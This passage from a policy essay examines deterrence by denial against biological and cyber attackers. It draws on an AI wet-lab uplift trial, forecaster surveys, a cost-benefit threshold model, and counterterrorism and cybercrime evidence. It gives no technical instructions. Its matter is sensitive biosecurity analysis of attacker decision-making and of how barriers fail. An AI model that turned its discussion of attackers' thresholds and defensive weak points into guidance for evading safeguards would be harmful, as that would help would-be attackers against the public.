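The strongest reply to the sceptics is that proof may come too late. In a METR post, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial argues that developers should build safeguards before any trial proves they are needed. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Safeguards take months to build and test, so a company that waits for proof will have to rush them while the risky model is already in use. It can tighten the rules on a model it hosts, but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

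In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) consider relying on attackers' inexperience a weak security strategy. Nobody controls how inexperienced attackers are, and that barrier could weaken without anyone noticing.

These arguments are mostly compatible. METR's case for early safeguards holds even if the chance of an attack today is tiny, because being late could do so much harm. Arnold and Mauroni are mostly concerned with where scarce attention and expertise should go, which better laboratory trials would not settle. Their objection to spending on AI safeguards would be stronger if the money came from defences that also work against states and natural outbreaks.

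In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent after they learned the Active Site result. When asked to suppose that a future trial found 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI, against 5 percent without it, their median rose only to 0.7 percent. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to roughly double the risk, which makes sense if most people who gained the skill would never use it and accidents account for part of the total.

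### What would-be attackers believe

The same forecasters show how easily people overestimate AI. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked them what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. The sample included 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
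| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. They also greatly overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so part of their error had nothing to do with AI. If people who work with viruses can be this wrong, someone who has only read a few alarming news stories could easily be wrong too.

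Trying the work with AI seems to reduce people's confidence in its help, at least a little. During the Active Site trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping. A would-be attacker who knows AI mainly from the news is more like the participants without it. Some such attackers might give up once the work proved harder than they expected, as others may have done before AI. But the trial used paid volunteers and 2025 models, and Aum Shinrikyo kept going through years of failure. A model that gives better advice might also keep people confident for longer.

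Public warnings can draw attackers' attention to biological weapons. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easily people could make them. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy quotes the message in its history of al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which it says began the following month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The message is one man's account, and al-Qaeda already wanted to kill on a large scale, but it is direct evidence that public warnings influenced which weapon a terrorist group considered.

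No published study appears to have tested whether publicity about AI leads more people to attempt biological attacks. A direct test would be very difficult because attempts are so rare that even a doubling could go unnoticed for years. Researchers could instead test whether news stories about AI change how easy people think an attack would be. Court records and seized devices might also show whether such coverage had led plotters to think an attack would be easier.

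Until someone does this work, it seems unwise for companies and officials to exaggerate how much AI helps. They do have to discuss the risk, because the public needs to know why a model refuses certain questions and legislators need to know what they are regulating. But "AI lets anyone make a bioweapon" is false on the present evidence, and it is also the message most likely to encourage a would-be attacker. It would be more accurate to say that AI helps trained biologists more than beginners, and that about 95 percent of the beginners in the one large laboratory trial failed even with its help.

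## When does a lower chance of success change a decision to attack?

A headline that makes an attack look easier creates a new attacker, and a defence deters a potential one, only if it changes that person's mind about whether an attempt is worthwhile. Economists and deterrence theorists use a simple formula to calculate how far the chance of success must fall before a person gives up.

### The threshold

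Trager and Zagorcheva state the basic rule in words: terrorists hold back when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefits of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. Adding the cost of the attempt and the value of doing something else gives a fuller version, in which a person tries if

pV − C − qL > U

Here p is the chance of success as the person sees it, and V is how much success is worth to them. C is the money, time and effort the attempt takes, q is the chance that the police catch them, and L is what they would lose if caught. U is the value of their best alternative, which might be another kind of attack or staying at home. The units are arbitrary, so a V of 100 means only that the person values success ten times as much as something they value at 10.

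Rearranging the formula gives the lowest chance of success at which the attempt is worthwhile:

p* = (U + C + qL) / V

The person tries if they put their chance above p* and gives up if they put it below.

In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) treats denial as affecting the aggressor's chance of success and punishment as affecting the aggressor's costs. In the formula, denial lowers p, or lowers V by making success count for less, while punishment raises q or L. Barriers can also raise C, because getting past them takes time and money.

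*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) calculates a similar threshold for cyber attacks. Attacking is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being blocked exceeds one minus the cost divided by the benefit. This is the formula above for an attacker who expects no punishment and would gain nothing by doing something else.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to someone and they would lose 10 by making the attempt. The police have a 10 percent chance of catching them, in which case they would lose another 50, and their best alternative is worth 5. They will try if they think their chance of success is above the threshold of (5 + 10 + 5) / 100, or 20 percent.

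Now suppose the person faces four barriers and has a 70 percent chance of getting past each one, whatever happens at the others. Their chance of getting past all four is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so they try. If the defender tightens one barrier so that they would pass it only half the time, their overall chance falls to about 0.17 and they give up. The four barriers together deter this person, even though each one alone would let through at least half of the attempts.

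Tightening that barrier only to 60 percent would have left the chance of success at 0.21, and the person would still have tried. The change would have had some value, because the attempt would have been more likely to fail. Real people have many different thresholds, so each improvement probably deters a few of them.

The threshold also depends on L and U. Someone who doesn't care about capture has an L of zero and a threshold of 0.15, so the tightened barrier no longer deters them. A better alternative raises the threshold. If U were 15, the same person's threshold would be 0.30 and they would give up even without the tightened barrier, though the alternative might be a bomb. Doing nothing can also feel like a loss, as Wilner (2008) notes in *Global Counterterrorism*, drawing on the political scientist Gary Schaub. If giving up felt like losing 10, U would be −10 and the threshold would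 fall to 0.05.

A barrier should deter more people if they know about it beforehand than if they discover it late. Someone who has already passed two of the 70 percent barriers has a 0.35 chance of passing the remaining two, and has already spent part of the resources needed. A person who would never have started if they had known about all four barriers may therefore carry on if they learn of the last two halfway through.

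### Wrong beliefs and high stakes

Now suppose the person misjudges their chances. The defender has tightened the one barrier, but the person wrongly believes they have a 90 percent chance of getting past each of two 70 percent barriers. They go ahead because they think their overall chance of success is 0.28, when it is really 0.17. Deterrence has failed, although the barriers will probably still stop the attack.

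Small errors compound when there are several barriers. Someone who thinks they have an 80 percent chance of getting past each of the four original barriers, when the true chance is 70 percent, will put their overall chance of success at 41 percent instead of 24 percent. Errors this large are plausible, since the virologists who forecast the Active Site trial were further off. Mistakes can also help the defender, since someone who overestimates a barrier may give up an attempt that had a fair chance of success.

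Deterrence is much harder when the person cares a great deal about success. If V rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.02. If people pass each barrier 70 percent of the time, a defender would then need eleven barriers instead of five to push the chance of success below the threshold. The later section on where deterrence breaks down covers which real attackers are like this.

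| Situation | Believed chance | Real chance | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four barriers at 70% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Tries |
| One barrier tightened to 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Gives up |
| Same barriers, two of them overrated | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Tries |
| Same barriers, success worth ten times as much | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 | Tries |

### Repeated attempts

The example so far gives the person one attempt. With three independent attempts, each with a 0.17 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 43 percent (1 − 0.83³). Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses the same calculation to examine whether AI will help cyber attackers by letting them make huge numbers of varied attempts. The result is fairly encouraging for defenders. Each extra barrier multiplies the chance of success on each attempt by another fraction,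 so a few more barriers can offset an enormous increase in attempts. In the example, a fifth barrier that people pass half the time would cut the chance of at least one success from 43 to 24 percent.

Being able to try again can also change the decision. Each try in the example is worth about 2 to the person (17 for the chance of success, minus 10 for the cost and 5 for the risk of capture), which is less than the 5 they would get from their alternative. If they would stop early only after success or capture, a plan to try up to three times is worth 4.9, and a plan to try up to four times is worth 5.8, which beats the alternative. The same barriers can therefore deter someone who can try only once but fail to deter someone with money, patience and no police attention, all of which Aum Shinrikyo had for years.

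Detection is the best defense against repeated attempts. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief* (Schechter and Smith 2003) studies computer thieves who use one method on victim after victim until someone discovers it. The thief's total expected profit is the expected profit from a single theft divided by the chance that each theft gives the method away. Doubling that chance halves the total, even if defenders get no better at blocking thefts or convicting thieves. The effect is even stronger in the worked example. If the police had a 20 percent chance of catching the person at each try, every try would have a negative expected value, and no number of repeats would help.

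These calculations assume that the tries are independent. Lohn points out that a computer worm's attempts on a given target usually all succeed or all fail, because they are all the same. Someone who makes the same mistake three times has in effect had one try, so 43 percent is too high an estimate of their chance of success.

Learning has the opposite effect, because it reduces the number of failures before a success. In the example, someone who starts from scratch each time will fail nearly five times on average before succeeding. If they keep what they have already solved and redo only the step that failed, the average falls to just over two.

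Each failure also gives the police another chance to notice the attacker, so barriers that an attacker will eventually get past can still be useful. Lohn imagines 100,000 attackers who learn from their failures, facing 15 barriers that each take about 20 attempts to break. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, the chance that anyone gets through is under 5 percent. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in a hundred million. The figures are for an idealised computer network, and nobody should expect such odds in biology, but they show how much detection can add to barriers that only cause delay.

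### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying the barriers' pass rates gives the correct chance of success only if getting past one barrier makes a person no more likely to get past the others. In the example, if everyone who could pass the 50 percent barrier could also pass the other three, the chance of success would be 0.50 instead of 0.17.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety measures that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of the measures add no protection.

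Most real cases lie between these extremes, but even a small shared weakness can matter. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a paper about the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) notes that a small common cause of failure can dominate the chance that two barriers fail together. Suppose that one time in ten, something lets the person in the example past all four barriers at once, while each barrier's overall pass rate stays the same. Their chance of getting past all four rises from 0.17 to 0.22. That is above the threshold, so a person who knows about the weakness would no longer be deterred.

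Using different people or companies to build each barrier doesn't guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training tend to make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safety measure that fails in different circumstances from the others to a more reliable one that shares their weaknesses. The same reasoning applies to barriers against biological attack.

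Barriers can also fail together because some people are better at getting past all of them. Suppose half the people facing four barriers are skilled and pass each one 90 percent of the time, while the other half pass each one 50 percent of the time. A skilled person then gets past all four 66 percent of the time and an unskilled person 6 percent, for an average of 36 percent. Multiplying the average pass rate of 70 percent across the four barriers would give only 24 percent. If people attempt an attack only when their chance of success is at least 20 percent, the unskilled half give up and the skilled half try.

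### Why deterrence and defence multiply

The expected harm from attacks, which Snyder split into probability and damage, can be split further:

potential attackers × share who try × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success

Deterrence lowers the share of people who attempt an attack, and defence lowers each attempt's chance of success, so each leaves fewer successful attacks for the other to prevent. Suppose 100 people are considering an attack, 10 percent of them will try, and each attempt has a 0.24 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 2.4. If a tighter barrier cuts the chance of success to 0.17 without deterring anyone, the expected number falls to 1.7. If the barrier also cuts the share who try to 6 percent, the number falls to 1.0, so two fairly modest changes together reduce expected successes by 57 percent.

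Because the effects of deterrence and interception multiply, adding up their separate savings overstates the total. *A Framework for Estimating the Value of Deterrence* (John, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) works through an invented case of an airport that introduces sniffer dogs. The dogs reduce expected losses by $35.7 million a year. Deterrence alone would have saved $28.2 million and better interception alone $25.5 million. Those add up to $53.7 million, which is too high because deterred attacks don't need to be intercepted. A government that counted both benefits in full would pay too much for the dogs.

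Deterrence can also cost more than it is worth. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who decides how much to spend before an attacker decides how hard to look for weaknesses. The cheapest defence that deters the attacker is not always the best one for the defender, who sometimes does better to accept some attacks and repair the damage quickly. That is sensible for a hacked website, but much less so for an epidemic, where a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

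The multiplication also assumes that the people who give up are typical, and they probably aren't. In the example with skilled and unskilled people, deterrence halves the number who try but cuts the expected number of successes by only 9 percent, because each person it deters would probably have failed anyway. Counting deterred attackers can therefore make a defence look much more effective than it is.

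### How far to trust the formula

Few would-be attackers multiply probabilities, but a person who drops a plan because "it'll never work" has made roughly the right comparison without any arithmetic. Wilner also reports the argument of the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein that equally rational people can differ over how much risk they will take. The exact threshold of 0.20 therefore means little, but it is much safer to assume that people give up when the chance of success is low enough.

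Average returns also matter more to some attackers than to others. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use them to explain why most internet users come to no harm each year despite all the possible attacks. Criminals who attack huge numbers of people need to make money on average, and many attacks that would work on somebody aren't profitable overall. A person planning a single attack gets one outcome, and may treat a 5 percent chance of success like a lottery ticket. Schechter and Smith assume that thieves avoid attacks they expect to lose money on, and explicitly contrast them with terrorists.

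Some people value the attempt itself because it might bring them revenge, fame, or the respect of a group or leader, whether or not the attack works. Adding the value of trying, A, to the left side of the formula lowers the threshold to (U + C + qL − A) / V. In the worked example, an A of 15 lowers it from 0.20 to 0.05, and an A of 20 lowers it to zero. At that point, barriers can still stop the person but can't deter them by making failure likely.

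The hardest problem is that nobody can measure V or A. The formula can therefore be made to fit any behaviour after the fact, by assuming that those who kept trying valued success highly and those who stopped did not. Aum's persistence could reflect a very high V, a liking for the attempt itself, or a badly mistaken estimate of p, and the formula can't show which. John and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a theory of how the attacker thinks, and all the probabilities in their airport example are invented. The values also differ from one group to the next. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (2008) examined ten conflicts, from the Barbary pirates to Hezbollah, and found that states had deterred some of these groups, but mostly by trial and error and with no method that worked for all of them.

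The formula therefore can't predict whether a particular person will attack, but it can help compare defences, because some comparisons hold whatever V is. If two measures cost the same and differ only in how much they lower people's believed chance of success, the one that lowers it more will deter at least as many people, though obstacles may make some people angrier and more determined. Lowering the real chance of success from 0.24 to 0.17 also makes attempts fail more often, however much the attacker wants to succeed.

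## What does counterterrorism research show about denial?

Researchers study what attackers do when a defence improves, because nobody can measure how much an attacker wants to succeed. Biological attacks are too rare for that kind of study, so most of the evidence comes from hijackings, attacks on embassies and suicide bombings. It suggests that denial can make terrorists give up a method of attack, and that some then switch to another.

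### The case that it works

Deterrence by denial depends on "causing hopelessness", a phrase Trager and Zagorcheva take from a RAND study, whereas punishment works through fear. Even people who are ready to die can lose hope of succeeding, and large attacks take long enough to prepare that they have time to do so. Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, began planning and recruiting in 1996. He and his associates spent the next five years arranging money, visas, flying lessons and targets, and they could have given up at any stage if the plan had started to look hopeless.

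Trager and Zagorcheva argue that threats deter more easily in the early stages, when success is most uncertain, and the same should hold for denial. They also think denial could work on every kind of terrorist group, including groups that want nothing a government could offer. If governments protect likely targets and refuse concessions, groups gain less from terrorism and have less reason to use it. This argument is more convincing for groups that use violence to win concessions than for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had no use for them.

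Wilner made a related argument in a 2008 paper and later in his book *Deterring Rational Fanatics*. Even a terrorist group with fanatical members has leaders with specific aims, who must recruit, train, arm and fund their followers. A defence may therefore matter a great deal to the person choosing a suicide bomber's target, even if it means nothing to the bomber.

Wilner was less sure that defences had deterred al-Qaeda. After September 11, it became nearly impossible to carry box cutters onto a plane. After Richard Reid tried to destroy an airliner with a shoe bomb in December 2001, it became harder to get explosives past a checkpoint. The next major plot, which the authorities foiled in 2006, involved liquid explosives. The plotters had changed their weapon but were still trying to attack airliners, which were among the best-protected targets in the world.

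Wilner and Andreas Wenger then edited *Deterring Terrorism* (2012), a collection of theory, case studies and possible ways to measure success. One reviewer, Joshua Sinai, called it a first step in building the theory, but there was little evidence for it. START (2012) scored several claims about denial by how much support they had. It gave a 0 to the claim that groups hold back when they doubt an attack would serve their ultimate goals, having found no studies for or against the claim. It gave a 1, for anecdotal support only, to the claim that such doubts matter more than the fear that a particular attack will fail.

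START was more definite about security measures, saying they "often only shift the tactic or target" instead of reducing violence. That judgment relies heavily on studies of airport metal detectors.

### Metal detectors and hijackings

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that hijackings had since become much rarer. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler followed this up. They reasoned that terrorist groups have limited resources and economise much as businesses do, so if one kind of attack comes to require more resources, a group will switch to a similar kind. Cauley and Im had published an early test of this idea in 1988, using incidents from 1968 to 1979.

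*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988 to test whether the numbers shifted after each of six policies took effect. In its model, the number of attacks of each kind depended on recent numbers of every kind. A study of hijackings alone would have missed any increase in kidnappings.

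After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) still found the detectors more successful than better embassy security, tougher American laws or the 1986 air raid on Libya.

In 2006 the criminologists Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven rigorous evaluations of any counterterrorism measure. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises their estimates for airport security, which draw on five studies. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other terrorist attacks rose by about 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but the change in the combined total was not.

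These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that airport security merely shifted terrorists to other kinds of attack. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they analysed many of the same attacks and are not independent tests. Kidnappings and bombings may also have risen in the 1970s for reasons unrelated to airports. The totals count a hijacking that ended peacefully the same as an assassination, so they don't measure whether people were safer.

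Many hijackers were not terrorists. Some wanted to reach Cuba, and others wanted a ransom. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) analyzed the two groups separately and found that the security measures they studied reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists. If so, much of the fall in hijackings came from people who would probably never have become kidnappers or assassins, and the rise in other attacks can't be explained simply by the same people changing methods. The study also found that clusters of hijackings tended to lead to more only when the hijackers had succeeded. Deterrence by denial predicts this, because people judge their own chances partly by what happened to others.

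For biological attacks, this suggests that barriers may put off the curious and the opportunistic more easily than a committed group.

### Embassies, streets and random patrols

Lum and colleagues also counted how often each measure was followed by a rise or fall in attacks. One study could supply several results, so the totals in this table are larger than the number of studies.

| Measure | Attacks fell | No clear change | Attacks rose |
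|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | 12 | 3 | 13 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| Military strikes | 0 | 5 | 6 |

All 12 decreases after airport screening were in hijackings, and the 13 increases were in other kinds of attack. Lum and colleagues suggest that embassy security was less effective than airport screening because an airport is a controlled space, whereas diplomats have to travel. If they are right, denial should work best at points that every attacker has to pass through.

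Military strikes did worst. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, contrasts defensive measures, which make attacks harder to carry out or less likely to succeed, with proactive ones, which aim to capture or kill terrorists. A terrorist who is captured or killed can't switch to another target, but the Israeli and U.S. strikes in the table left most of those countries' enemies free and may have made them angrier.

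Attacks can become deadlier when attackers switch targets. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when attackers bypassed protected facilities and went after people instead, there may have been fewer attacks but more people killed or hurt.

Denial can also move the danger to other countries. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because it thought American sites in Africa were easier targets than those in the Middle East. Some analysts concluded that defences were futile, but Trager and Zagorcheva argue that without them al-Qaeda could have struck more valuable targets just as easily. That is a fair point from the American perspective, but most of the more than 200 people killed were Kenyans and Tanzanians. Moving the danger abroad would be even worse with a contagious disease, which could spread back to the well-defended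 country.

Attackers do not always switch targets or methods, at least in ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make particular crimes harder or riskier. They found signs of displacement in 26 percent of their observations. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure didn't cover. Burglars are probably easier to discourage than terrorists, so displacement may be more common in terrorism.

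Defenders can also make it harder to find a softer target. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software to randomise their vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. If guards always cover the same two of four entrances, an attacker who watches for a week can use the other two. If they choose two at random each day, every entrance has a 50 percent chance of being guarded, so there is no safe one to switch to. The reasoning is sound, but attacks on any one airport are so rare that their absence can't show whether the patrols deter anyone.

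### Israel and Hamas

Israel has faced the same opponents for decades, so researchers can study whether denial changed those groups' behaviour over time. In *Managing Non-State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence-by-Denial*, Kirchofer (2017) argued that it did. In cumulative deterrence, a state repeatedly defeats or punishes attacks until the opponent learns that violence won't achieve its aims. Kirchofer credited Israel with "considerable, though certainly not complete, successes" against Fatah and Hamas.

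The best evidence concerns suicide bombings. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel sped up construction of a barrier in the West Bank, added checkpoints and improved its intelligence. According to one account that Kirchofer quotes, the Israeli security service was stopping 95 percent of attempted attacks by 2004. The barrier forced separate cells to work together, which gave Israeli intelligence more chances to discover them. Hamas's suicide attacks fell sharply between 2003 and 2005 and had stopped by 2007. Khaled Meshaal, a Hamas leader, blamed "difficulties on the ground", including the Israeli army's measures.

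An opponent's admission of this kind is rare and valuable. But Israel was also killing Hamas's leaders at the time, and Kirchofer credits those killings with pushing Hamas towards a ceasefire in 2003. The case can't show how much denial would have achieved without punishment.

As suicide attacks became harder, Hamas also shifted toward rockets and mortars, which were much less deadly. After a war in 2014, the Gaza border became quieter than at any time since Hamas took over the territory in 2007. Hamas even arrested members of other groups for firing rockets, although it had quickly rebuilt its own arsenal. Kirchofer thought deterrence was the most likely explanation for the quiet, "at least for the time being".

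On October 7, 2023, Hamas and its allies broke through the Gaza border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Earlier rounds of fighting had not convinced Hamas that attacking Israel was hopeless.

Elli Lieberman's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* (2025), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, argues that Hamas was never deterred. He counts earlier failures of deterrence in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. He blames part of the disaster on the success of Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system. Because it made the rocket fire tolerable, Israel put off costlier action while Hamas grew stronger. Politicians also had reasons to believe deterrence was working.

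Lieberman recommends a ground offensive that defeats the group's strategy, followed by a withdrawal. He cites the 17 years in which deterrence held on the Lebanese border after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah. But his evidence has much the same weakness as Kirchofer's. Hezbollah was also building up its forces during those years, and it began firing on Israel the day after Hamas attacked.

Amir Lupovici points out in INSS's *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack* (2024) that Hamas governed a territory and a population, so it had more to lose than most terrorist groups and should have been easier to deter. He thinks it attacked when it did mainly because it expected its position to worsen as Israel improved relations with Saudi Arabia and other countries in the region. In the formula, the value to Hamas of doing nothing had fallen, and better defences would not have raised it.

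Kirchofer's narrower finding still holds after October 7. The barrier, the checkpoints and better intelligence very probably helped make suicide bombing unattractive to Hamas. He also warned that terrorism was likely to return if its causes remained. But the attack contradicted his reading of the quiet after 2014. Trager and Zagorcheva had described this danger in 2005, writing that a group may hold back while it builds up for a larger strike, and that the lull can make a state complacent.

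They misjudged a lull themselves. Their article describes a 1996 agreement that limited the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah as generally successful "to the present day", but war broke out in July 2006, a few months after the article appeared.

### When switching is still a gain

Pushing an attacker towards another method helps if the new method has a lower expected death toll. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biological plot has a 1 percent chance of starting an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, so its expected toll is 1,000 deaths. If a defence leads the plotter to plant a bomb instead, with a 50 percent chance of killing 20 people, the expected toll falls to 10.

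Most biological plots on record are far less dangerous than that. A poisoner with a 5 percent chance of killing two people has an expected toll of 0.1, so pushing that person towards the same bomb would add about ten expected deaths, which is the danger Binder raised. On these numbers, though, a government would have to push 100 poisoners into bombing to cancel out the benefit of deterring one person who could start an epidemic. The actual tradeoff is probably better still, because not everyone who is deterred switches to bombing.

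The gain from denial disappears if the attacker switches to an equally dangerous biological method or finds a less careful supplier. Delaying an attack helps only if the defender uses the time. Trager and Zagorcheva think a lull can be worthwhile because it gives a state longer to pursue the group. But a delay can also help the attacker, because technology that makes an attack easier may improve in the meantime.

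Governments can try to influence what attackers switch to. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate resources on whichever group proves most dangerous, which gives every group a reason to be less violent than its rivals. This is deterrence by punishment, but it could work alongside denial. A group has two reasons to stay with ordinary weapons if obstacles make a biological attack look unlikely to succeed and an attempt would bring far more police attention than an ordinary plot. The threat of police attention would probably not deter a lone attacker who expects to die.

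### Counting attacks that never happened

Attacks that defences discouraged are much harder to count, because a deterred attacker does nothing visible. Wilner cites a strict test from Lebow and Stein, who require evidence both that the challenger considered an attack and that the defender tried to deter it. Very few cases of possible biological terrorism could pass this test.

The metal-detector studies avoided this problem by comparing rates of attack, which requires a lot of attacks. START has recorded only 28 biological attacks and attempts since 1990, or about eight per decade. If a new safeguard halved that rate, researchers would expect four in the next decade. But even if the safeguard did nothing, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of four or fewer. Ten years of data would therefore not normally be enough to show that a safeguard had worked, even if it had halved the rate.

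Public statements by the people a state hopes to deter can help show whether deterrence works, but the speakers may have other reasons for making them. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said after the 2006 war that he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers if he had known it would lead to such a war. Lieberman treats this as evidence that deterrence can work. But Nasrallah was speaking to a country that had just suffered a month of bombing, so he had good reason to express regret.

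Private records are more trustworthy but often reach researchers late. Lieberman also cites a recording in which Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser, who died in 1970, told other Arab leaders that they lacked the military capability to confront Israel. The recording supports the view that Israeli strength had restrained him, but researchers got it decades after the decisions in question. Police and soldiers sometimes seize such records sooner. START cites a captured assessment of the Islamic State of Iraq as an example of groups' sensitivity to operational risk. But secretive groups may write down little about plans they rejected.

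Abandoned plots come closest to direct evidence of whether denial works, but plotters often give up for a mix of reasons, as Iyman Faris did with his plan to attack the Brooklyn Bridge. The police also learn mainly about plotters who attracted attention for some other reason.

Interviews could fill part of this gap. Juelich's conversations with former Boko Haram members show that some people will describe how their group used technology. Similar interviews could reveal which weapons a group considered and why it dropped them. Former members may misremember or try to make themselves look better, so interviewers would need to compare several accounts. Interviewers would also learn more by first asking about all the options a group discussed and only then mentioning biological weapons, because a direct question about laboratory controls could lead people to overstate the controls' effect.

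## What does research on cyber attacks show about denial?

Cyber attacks are so common that researchers can track, week by week, how attackers respond when police obstruct them. The best measurements concern websites that sell attacks to amateurs. When police seized dozens of these sites at once, attacks fell by a fifth to two fifths, then recovered within about six weeks. Long before these measurements existed, theorists were arguing over whether denial could work online at all.

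### The argument over cyber deterrence

Lonergan and Montgomery (2022), in *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, describe why many early writers doubted that nuclear-style deterrence would work on computer networks. Attackers prefer secrecy, so a victim may not know whom to threaten. The tools are cheap, so there are many possible attackers. Cyber retaliation also does little damage compared with ordinary weapons, so threats of it are less believable.

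As with terrorists, denial can work on unidentified cyber attackers. The political scientist Joseph Nye makes this point in *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019).

*Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2021) makes a case for denial. Soesanto's *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (2022) explains that Borghard and Lonergan separate defence, which protects one's own networks, from denial, which targets the attacker's tools, infrastructure and organisation. An attacker might then hold back because the attack looks likely to fail or because preparing it takes too much time, patience and money. Borghard and Lonergan's article is mainly about American policy towards hostile governments, but police use a similar approach against criminals when they seize servers and websites.

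In a passage that Soesanto quotes, Martin Libicki of RAND had already written that claims that defences discourage attempts "need to be viewed cautiously". Soesanto agrees. He notes that the available data show no correlation between what organisations spend on security and how often attackers get in, and he suspects that a very well-protected computer may attract the most skilled and persistent attackers. The missing correlation is weak evidence, because organisations that expect more attacks probably spend more. The formula given earlier provides a simpler reason for doubt. If a try costs a thousandth of what success is worth, and the attacker has nothing better to do and no fear of arrest, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in a thousand, and few defences push it below that.

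Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett reject deterrence as a strategy for cyberspace. They argue that rivals online are in "constant contact", so there is no initial calm for deterrence to preserve. They instead want states to operate continuously in and around their rivals' networks, an approach known as persistent engagement. They expect rivals to work out unspoken rules over time about what is acceptable.

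US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, adopted much of this thinking in 2018. It disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian online propaganda organisation, before that year's congressional elections, and in 2020 it interfered with Trickbot, a network of infected computers, but both recovered. Soesanto thinks we can't tell from public evidence whether either operation changed the attackers' thinking. He also notes that Borghard and Lonergan recommend much the same kind of operation. They differ from Fischerkeller and Harknett mainly in what they expect from it. Borghard and Lonergan think an opponent who keeps losing tools may start to hold back, while Fischerkeller and Harknett expect the contest to go on.

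Nye thinks the dispute sets up a false choice, partly because people still judge deterrence by the standard of nuclear weapons, where the aim is to prevent every attack. He compares cyber deterrence to deterring crime, which governments can only partly prevent. He also expects denial to matter more against non-state actors than against major states, whose intelligence services can get through most defences given time. Lonergan and Montgomery say in a note that non-state actors are harder to deter. These claims can both be true, because threats work badly on people who are hard to find, so deterring them depends more on denial.

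### When police seize the tools

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. (This "denial" is unrelated to deterrence by denial.) Websites called booters launch these attacks for customers, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a largely unskilled clientele, including teenagers who disrupt online exams and gamers who knock opponents offline. Like the novices who worry biosecurity specialists, these customers rely on someone else's tool to do what they couldn't do alone.

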